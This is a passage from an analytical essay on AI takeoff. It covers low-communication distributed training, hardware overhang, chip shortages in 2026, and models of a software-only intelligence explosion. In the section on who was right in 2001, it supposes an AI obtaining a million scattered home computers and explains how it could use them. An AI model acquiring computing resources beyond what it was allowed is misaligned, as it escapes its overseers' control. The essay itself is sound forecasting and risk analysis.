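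### Exchanging updates less often

Volunteers on the Internet can't lay their own fibre, so they have to send less data. Suppose a model has ten billion weights and each machine's update is two bytes per weight, or 20 gigabytes. Over a link of one gigabit a second, an exchange takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange follows every step, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time. If the machines exchange updates only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and are idle about 3 percent of the time.

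It isn't obvious that training would still work, because in 500 steps the copies of the model could drift far apart. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and others at DeepMind published a method that mostly solves this problem, called DiLoCo (for distributed low-communication training):

1. Give each group of machines, called a learner, a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Let each learner train alone for a few hundred steps.
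3. Subtract each learner's new weights from its old ones to see how far and in what direction it has moved.
4. Average these differences and treat the result as one large gradient, which a second optimiser uses to update the shared model.
5. Send the new weights to every learner and repeat.

The second optimiser has momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this works much better than simply averaging the learners' weights.

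Epoch AI reports that the original method lost only a little performance with 500 steps between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small language model with two learners. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, was 34.1 when the learners exchanged updates every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.4 every 512. With four learners, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging every step, so differences of about one point could be noise.

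Adding learners makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one learner to eight is about equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 learners would need six times as much compute as one cluster to reach the same performance. This would be very wasteful, but they would still do as much useful work as about 1,700 perfectly connected learners. Rogers expected performance to fall as machines were added. This trend doesn't show a fall, but extending it to 10,000 learners goes far beyond anything researchers have tested.

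Loose connections can even be an advantage, because chips break down. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, each failure interrupts the whole run. Douillard and colleagues simulated such failures and compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Useful time with 150,000 chips | Useful time with 1.2 million chips | Gain in useful work from eight times the chips |
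|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 3.0-fold |
| Training that can continue without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 5.3-fold |
| Eight separate learners | 98% | 88% | 7.2-fold |

In the last arrangement, a central program combines whatever updates have arrived and doesn't wait for a learner that has stopped. A model with five billion weights, trained under the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary training without failures. The real experiments used only thousands of chips and models of up to nine billion weights, so it's uncertain whether the method works as well for the largest models.

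### What people have trained over the Internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented model trained over the Internet. The table compares this model, Covenant-72B, with two earlier Internet projects and two models trained in data centres. For the language models with known sizes, I estimated compute as 6 × weights × tokens.

| Model | Trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute |
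|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience | over the Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | over the Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla (2022) | in a data centre | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025) | in a data centre | not published | not published | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

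Covenant-72B took slightly less compute than DeepMind used for Chinchilla four years earlier, and about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. It scored 67.1 percent on the MMLU exam. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size from 2023, scored 65.6 percent under the same conditions but did better than Covenant-72B on some tests of common sense.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B project, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing to a typical round. Each trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82 percent. A program tested samples of the contributions to see whether they improved the model. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helped catch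 people who copied others' work.

To save bandwidth, each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took two bits for its value and twelve for its position in the block. This made the update about 146 times smaller than one that used 32 bits for every number. Participants stored whatever they hadn't sent and added it to the next round.

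Lidin and colleagues say that these exchanges used ordinary Internet connections, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. That limit is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds they report. By the arithmetic above, an update is about two gigabytes, so downloading twenty of them at that speed would take over ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips. Those chips were Nvidia B200s, and a machine with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The project shows that distant clusters can train a good model together, but its participants had much better equipment than the home computers Yudkowsky had in mind.

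A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes the record. It announced that in July 2025 it had trained a model with 107 billion weights over links of one gigabit a second. The number of weights alone doesn't show how much training a model received, and the company promised in the same press release to train the model again in public and release the results. An experiment in June 2026 was closer to the picture from 2001. The company Pluralis trained a model with eight billion weights on thousands of mixed graphics processors, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

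Pluralis splits the network among machines so that no participant has to store all of it. Epoch AI explains that this becomes easier with larger networks. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that has to pass to the next machine but quadruples each machine's calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Rogers had expected the opposite, that harder problems would make the peak come sooner.

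Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used to train models over the Internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both rates continued, the thousandfold gap between the two groups would close in about five years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, supplied 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the runs that produced the leading models of 2023 and early 2024.

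### Copies that rarely need to exchange anything

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines than text prediction, because most of the work is producing attempts, which don't depend on one another. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, more than 800 machines produced attempts at problems, while a smaller group used the scored attempts to update the model. Producing the attempts took about four times as much compute as the updating. In this kind of training, the attempts can come from a version of the model several updates old, so the machines producing them don't have to wait for the latest weights. Leitl's breeding programme and Goertzel's example of breeding procedures on remote computers have almost the same structure.

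Copies of a finished model can work separately too. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With a thousand copies that chance is 63 percent, and with ten thousand success is almost certain. The copies don't need to communicate until one has an answer, so a delay of 100 milliseconds between them doesn't slow the search.

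Running many copies of a model, like searching through programs, works best when a computer can check the answers. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. If each copy has a one in a billion chance of succeeding, ten thousand copies together still have only a one in 100,000 chance.

Adding copies also brings a smaller return when the aim is a better answer instead of a correct one. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand 3.2, and the best of a million 4.9. The first thousand copies therefore help much more than the next 999,000. A cleverer model, which raises the whole curve, may well help more than a huge number of extra copies.

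Amdahl's law also limits agents that divide up one large project. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, such as experiments whose results determine what to try next, no number of agents can finish the project more than ten times as fast as one agent could. The agents also have to keep track of one another's work. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a large team in which everyone consults everyone would spend most of its time communicating. Human organisations avoid this by dividing the work into parts that need little contact, and Yudkowsky proposed the same for a seed AI.

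### Who was right in 2001

Rogers was right about the Internet of 2001. Half a billion computers at 10⁹ operations a second could in principle have completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight months. But a typical home computer had about 128 megabytes of memory, so a single copy of Chinchilla would have filled the memory of more than a thousand. Passing one token's 8,192 numbers to the next layer over a modem would have taken about four seconds. With 80 layers, the model would have needed at least five minutes to produce each token and more than eight hours to produce an answer of a hundred tokens. During training, the computers could have worked on many tokens at once, but keeping them all busy would have required batches far larger than the critical batch size.

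Rogers was also right that a well-built cluster would outperform the Internet. Leading companies still train their best models on closely linked chips, and projects that train over the Internet are years behind. But he wrongly treated the interdependence of the work as fixed. Covenant-72B's participants sent their results about every 21 minutes, much as Yudkowsky had suggested collecting packages a minute or an hour later. Finney's circle turned out not to matter for training, because human researchers redesigned the work before there was an AI that needed it.

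Yudkowsky was right that people had been too quick to rule out slow links, but he gave no method for using them, and finding one took more than twenty years. Goertzel's answer has held up best. Generating a reply still needs fast links because each token depends on the ones before it, but computers almost anywhere can produce and test separate attempts. An AI that obtained a million scattered home computers today could use them mainly for such attempts, and only if each computer, or a small group with good connections, could hold a capable model.

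## Hardware overhang: spare computers when the software arrives

A hardware overhang exists when there are already enough computers to run many powerful AIs, but the software doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky described such a situation in 2001, before forecasters gave it that name, when he claimed that the Internet already had enough computing power for a superhuman AI. AI Impacts points out that if the owners of those computers switch them to AI once the software arrives, the first powerful AI will very soon be one of many. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI will stay rare for a while.

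People also use the term in other ways. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman reports that his friends gave different answers when he asked what it meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thinks this definition is useless, because with arbitrarily good methods somebody could train such an AI on very little hardware. He would prefer people to avoid the term or define it each time, but if it had to have one meaning, he would choose how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

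| What is waiting | What would put it to use |
|---|---|
| Chips that could run many copies of a powerful AI | Somebody finishes the software |
| Money and chips for a much larger training run | A company decides to spend more |
| The cluster that is training a model | The training run ends |
| Larger runs that developers have agreed not to attempt | A pause in AI development ends |

A company can have a hardware overhang for training models but not for serving customers. Kaplan's figures imply that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fifth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Anthropic could therefore probably have trained larger models, although it was so short of chips that it had to limit customers' use.

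### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument about takeoff concerns spare hardware for running AIs. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg sets it out roughly as follows:

1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it gets, because it can run faster, think harder or work as more copies.
2. More effective intelligence produces a bigger and faster intelligence explosion.
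3. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, so growth will depend on the supply of new hardware.
4. If software is the constraint, hardware will go on improving long after it is good enough for one human-level AI. Whoever finishes the software can then run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones.

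Suppose a project can just afford to run one human-level AI this year, and the same money buys twice as much hardware every two years. If the software is ready now, the project can run two copies in two years and 1,024 in twenty. If the software arrives twenty years from now, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff and pessimists a late, sudden one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. By this reasoning, people who think enough compute and a minimal design will suffice have a reason to expect a gradual takeoff, while those who think AI requires a theory of the mind should expect a sudden one. If McCarthy was right that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, anyone who found the missing program today would have a hardware overhang of many orders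 of magnitude. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, similarly wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, in which case the first AIs might be able to think far faster than people.

The premise that more hardware gives more effective intelligence is broadly right. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a reason to expect more than proportional gains, because a developer can use extra chips both to run more copies and to train a better model. In the simplest version, output is proportional to I × T, where I is the compute for running the model and T is the compute for training it, so doubling both quadruples the output. But the formula rests on a trade-off between I and T that holds over only a few orders of magnitude. It also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which Amdahl's law shows is false when much of the work has to happen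 in sequence.

The premise that a project limited by hardware will have little computing power left for extra copies is much weaker. It fits an AI that needs a huge computer just to run, but today's developers need their largest clusters for training, and running a trained model takes far less computing power.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the round figure used earlier for the largest runs of late 2026, requires a cluster that performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 100 days. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. When training ends, the same cluster could produce about 58 million tokens a second, enough to run about 580,000 copies of the model at 100 tokens a second each.

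The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and producing a token takes 2 × N, so a cluster that trained the model in T seconds can produce 3 × D / T tokens a second. A larger model takes more computing power to run, but it also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. The number of copies depends only on the amount of training data, the length of the training run and the speed of each copy.

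Other estimates are similar. The LessWrong essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) starts from the 24,000 chips Meta used to train a version of Llama 3. Each could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, so together they could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second. Another LessWrong essay, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, assumes a training run that uses a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year. It estimates an output of 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second.

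These figures count only arithmetic, and memory limits can lower them a lot. A few dozen chips can hold one set of weights and use it to serve many copies at once. But each copy needs its own working memory, the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for everything the copy has read or written in its current task. The chips must reread this cache for every new token.

Supplying 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed. Each has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If the weights take up half of it, the other half has room for this many copies:

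| Working memory per copy | Copies that fit in memory | Copies after the limit on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 1.2 million | 580,000 |
| 100 gigabytes | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 11,600 | 11,600 |

One commenter on devrandom's post thinks general AI may need a model as large as a brain, with about 100 trillion weights. If the model's cache took up only 1 percent as much memory as its weights, a million copies would need roughly ten million chips.

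Chips also do less useful arithmetic when a model is writing than during training, because they can process many tokens of a training text at once but have to generate new tokens one after another. Another commenter estimates that this makes writing 3 to 10 times less efficient than reading, which would reduce 580,000 copies to between 58,000 and 190,000.

Reasoning models shrink the overhang further because they generate so much text before they answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that if developers make a model more capable by using a hundred times more computation per task, instead of a larger training run, their cluster can handle only 1 percent as many tasks when the model is ready. The first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers. Ord points out that this could give safety researchers and governments a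 chance to study these systems before they transform society.

A company that already has many customers also gains less from the freed cluster. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why such a company should use about as much compute to run models as to train them. Suppose it uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running. If it used 10 units for training instead, it might need only 10 to serve the same customers, for a total of 20 units instead of 101. Adding the training cluster to a fleet of about the same size only doubles the fleet, and the company will probably want the cluster for its next training run.

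Even so, tens of thousands of copies are a lot. Shulman and Sandberg's early takeoff could be less gradual than they thought, because the hardware that limits training until it ends may still be enough to run many copies of the trained system.

### Whether a weaker AI would use the hardware first

One objection to the sudden scenario is that spare hardware is available to earlier AIs too. If an AI could achieve a great deal with it, one with slightly worse algorithms or training data should have achieved slightly less with the same hardware a little earlier. Capabilities would then rise continuously, though perhaps still quickly. Defenders of the sudden scenario reply that an AI either has the crucial insight or lacks it. Earlier AIs that lack it can't use the hardware well, so the jump comes with the first AI that has it.

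The reply works only if one insight makes an enormous difference by itself. Chess is a counterexample. By hippke's estimate, an ordinary computer from 1994 could have matched Kasparov if it had run a program from 2016, so the hardware overhang in chess was large. But nobody used it all at once, because programmers mostly improved their programs by a few rating points at a time. Gundlach's group found that even the transformer, which looks more like a single great insight, had only a small advantage on small computers, and that this advantage grew only as developers scaled it up.

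The large number of copies is another reason to expect weaker AIs to matter first. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that the 23 million tokens generated each second would far outnumber the people doing AI research. When AIs first contribute more to that research than people do, the average token will therefore be worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. The AIs will make up the difference with long chains of reasoning, many attempts and finely divided tasks. The essay also acknowledges that this argument could fail, because numbers and speed may not make up for a lack of intelligence. In that case, people would do most of the research until an AI became good enough, and then it would overtake them by a huge margin.

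Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence probably has thresholds. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the transition from chimpanzees to humans, which was gradual by human standards but so quick by evolutionary ones that other animals had no time to adapt. They suggest that even an AI that needs much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon make a thousand faster and smarter AIs possible. They see plenty of room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

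The chimpanzee example shows that a smooth change can still be too fast for everybody else, but not that spare hardware will cause a sudden jump. The objection about weaker AIs is a reason to think an overnight jump is less likely, but a much weaker argument against a takeoff that lasts a few months.

### Building AI early to avoid an overhang

In 2010, Sandberg considered whether people should build AI early if building it late would mean a sudden takeoff. He thought a late breakthrough would be dangerous because societies would be unprepared and the leading project would have an incentive to compromise on safety. One remedy was to remove the software obstacles sooner, but he assumed somebody would already have done so if it were easy. He also considered slowing hardware improvement, but asked who would want to do that.

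His other suggestion was to work on brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. He expected hardware to be the main constraint, so emulation might arrive while computing power was still scarce. But if the neuroscience took too long, it could also produce an overhang.

Altman gave the best-known version of the argument in February 2023. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay in which he made it, says that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. Altman added that shorter timelines would probably make takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The argument has three premises:

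- The supply of computing power grows with time, whether or not anyone builds general AI.
- More computing power at the start makes takeoff faster.
- A slower takeoff gives people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

If all three are true, delay has a real cost, although it might still be worth paying.

The first premise no longer holds up well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Companies built most of that capacity because AI was advancing, so the race that was supposed to use up the overhang also added vast amounts of new hardware.

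Altman himself tried to speed up that growth. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, written about a year after his essay, discusses a report that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. It quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call the argument an excuse, and say Altman's later conduct showed it was hollow. His conduct is good evidence of how seriously he took the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

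One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a better criticism, that if general AI came very soon, developers would not yet have made their training runs as large as they could afford, and so could enlarge them quickly. Early arrival may therefore mean fewer spare chips in the world, which is the only factor covered in Altman's sentence, but more room for a sudden rise in spending.

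*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models this trade-off by measuring an AI's capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It assumes that takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level by spending more, they must have made less progress on hardware or software, leaving more for AI to make quickly during takeoff.

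A larger training run also leaves a larger cluster for running AI researchers. In the model, a hundred times the spending means ten times the training data and ten times as many AI researchers afterwards, who together do about three times as much research. When developers increased their spending three times as fast before takeoff, takeoff's top speed more than doubled. Without the extra AI researchers, it rose by only 10 percent. The numbers are partly arbitrary, but they show that spending more to reach general AI sooner could easily make takeoff faster. A reader points out in the comments, in Altman's favour, that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, whereas it grows as the world makes more AI chips, so using it early leaves it less time to grow.

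The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for five years but allow everything else. If companies kept adding hardware fast enough to allow 3.6-fold growth a year, the largest run could jump about 600-fold when the pause ended. If budgets stayed flat and computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, as Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012, the jump would be less than sixfold. The size of the overhang therefore depends largely on whether the pause also slows investment in chips. It probably would, because companies would have less reason to buy hardware they weren't allowed to use for larger models. However, algorithms could still improve during the pause.

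Governments could also remove the limit in steps. Another commenter on the backfire model notes that technical constraints determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. A pause that ended all at once, or that one country secretly broke, would be much more dangerous than one that ended gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares add that spreading progress out doesn't help unless people use the time to learn how to make AI safe. They think nobody is close to knowing how, so building the next system sooner wouldn't solve the problem.

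### Whether hardware is waiting in late 2026

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI developers clearly had spare capacity they could use. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to chips designed for AI. Four years later, AI developers want more chips than they can get.

Rental prices are the clearest evidence against a large stock of idle chips. A chip normally loses value as newer ones replace it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and October 2026, the rental price of an H200 rose 160 percent and that of the older H100 rose 35 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive. If many good chips were idle and ready to use, their owners would compete to rent them out, and old chips would be cheap.

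Memory is scarce as well. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC expects supply to stay tight throughout 2027, with no relief before the second half of 2028. AI orders and long-term contracts already take up about half of memory manufacturers' capacity. Makers of phones and personal computers are raising their prices because they must compete for the rest. The shortage matters especially for running many copies, since each copy needs its own cache.

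Some chips are idle. The blogger kakashiii111 argues in *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components* that many are sitting unused because the data centres meant to house them aren't ready. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* also describes delays, as well as projects that companies announced and later cancelled or made much smaller. A new AI can't use these chips until they have electricity and cooling, so they are more like future supply than an overhang.

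A shortage doesn't rule out an overhang, because AI Impacts' definition includes hardware that its owners could switch to a new use. The chips that now write code and answer questions could run a better model as soon as somebody finished one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres each hold less than 2 percent of the world's AI chips, so a company that trained a model in one of them could in theory find at least about fifty times as much hardware elsewhere. In practice it would have to outbid the current users, many of whom have contracts for several years. A company with a very profitable AI could afford high prices, but the deals would take time, and rivals would want the same chips for their own models.

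The falling cost of AI has not left chips idle either, because people have given AI far more to do. Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell 13-fold a year, a rate at which a company could do the same work a year later with a small fraction of the hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Second Thoughts explains that one request to an agent can keep a model working for hours, and that a software engineer can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

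Late 2026 therefore looks much more like Shulman and Sandberg's early scenario than their late one. If Brockman is right that general AI is already here, it arrived during a hardware shortage, and its makers have had to ration it. New chip factories take years to build, so hardware alone probably can't support a takeoff of only weeks. Better software could still make one possible, because an algorithm needing a tenth of the computation would let existing chips do ten times as much work.

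## Whether better software alone can drive a fast takeoff

Chips are scarce and new factories are years away, so a takeoff lasting only months would have to come mostly from better software. So far, people have designed AI systems and added hardware to make the designs work. Once AI systems can do the design work, better designs might replace the need for more hardware. A software-only explosion would occur if AI-made software improvements kept speeding up AI progress while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

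The claim that better software alone can drive a fast takeoff is the seed-AI argument in a form that economists can study. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated it as a question about returns on investment, namely how much extra mental work an AI gains when it puts its mental work into finding better algorithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) replace the single self-improving AI with the research staff of a laboratory. They start from the point when AI systems can do every task in AI research. The cluster that trained such a system could run a huge number of copies, which would look for improvements that let the same chips run more or better researchers. Unlike the seed AIs imagined in the 1990s, these systems wouldn't have to understand their own minds, because they could work by trial and error as human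 researchers do.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson's simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. But the easy discoveries are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

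Suppose instead that the second doubling needs only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, though physical limits would end the process earlier.

The two cases differ in r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. (In 1998 Yudkowsky's *r* was the ratio between successive gains, a different quantity that also had a threshold of 1.) Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. A workforce twice as large does the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. This table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days:

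| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 |

The 30-day figure is a guess. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and that a vast automated workforce might shorten this to a month or two. Even with r at 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in the first year. A big enough initial jump in the research workforce could therefore produce a fairly fast takeoff without an explosion.

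r cannot stay above 1 forever, since there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the human level, because developers train AI systems with far more computation than a growing brain performs. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁷ used for a very large training run. Software would therefore have to double in efficiency about 13 times to learn as efficiently as a person. With Bradbury's higher estimate for the brain, it would take only six or seven doublings.

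### What past research suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved to how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates, which Eth and Davidson collect, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, so they put r at about 1 to 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

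Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use newer estimates for three fields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two span the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made these estimates, and their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the data are too weak to settle the question. For example, the estimates measure research effort partly by the number of people publishing in a field, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields.

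Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else limited it. They use a value of 1.4 for the returns to adding researchers, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. That value is generous, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

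The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that claims of explosive growth rest on assumptions nobody has adequately supported. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. It took about eighteen times as many researchers to keep chips improving at the usual pace in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He is right that the burden of proof belongs to people who predict an explosion. But a field can need ever more researchers and still have an r well above 1. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for computer hardware, where the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending. That figure may be too high, and it counts spending on equipment as well as labour.

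A more serious problem with the estimates is that they come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from new hardware, and some may be of no use without more computing power. Gundlach's results on the transformer show how this can happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability only until A reaches T. After that they add nothing unless T also grows, so with fixed hardware an intelligence explosion would stop however clever the AI researchers were.

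### Compute as a bottleneck on research

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = (aL^q + (1 − a)K^q)^(1/q)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, each set to 1 at today's level. The share parameter a measures how much labour counts compared with compute, and q measures how well each can replace the other. If q is negative, neither can fully make up for a lack of the other.

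Suppose a = 0.5, K = 1 and q = −0.2. As L grows without limit, L^q approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. With compute fixed, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would make progress only 32 times as fast.

| Research labour | Pace if q = −0.4 | Pace if q = −0.2 | Pace if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
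| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

One estimate of q for American manufacturing is −0.4. If AI research were similar, progress on the same chips could never reach six times today's pace. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so the pace would start to fall once it neared this ceiling.

Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He notes that economists usually estimate q from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. Their data cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of q are also closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to use whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks rather than the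 years a factory needs.

Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many tests of a given kind. A critic can reply that useful tests have to be nearly as large as the largest training runs, and that those runs keep growing, which uses up the savings. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, so developers could run considerably fewer tests of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, though those experiments also grew every year, which they couldn't do during a software-only explosion.

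Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and a ceiling below thirty times somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as optimising every part of the code and stopping hopeless experiments early. He concludes that q is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little at first. Whether the effect is little depends on one's standard, since with a thousand times today's labour, the pace would be 10 times today's if q is −0.2 and 32 times if q is 0.

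The ceiling depends just as much on a, which gets less attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If a company spends its money sensibly, labour's share of the cost should roughly match a, its share of the contribution. With a = 1/3 and q = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8. With a = 2/3 it would be 243. The salary estimate is a poor measure of a, because it is a couple of years old and the costs include final training runs, but it shows how unreliable the figure of 32 is.

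### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other at AI companies. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have greatly increased compute per employee in response.

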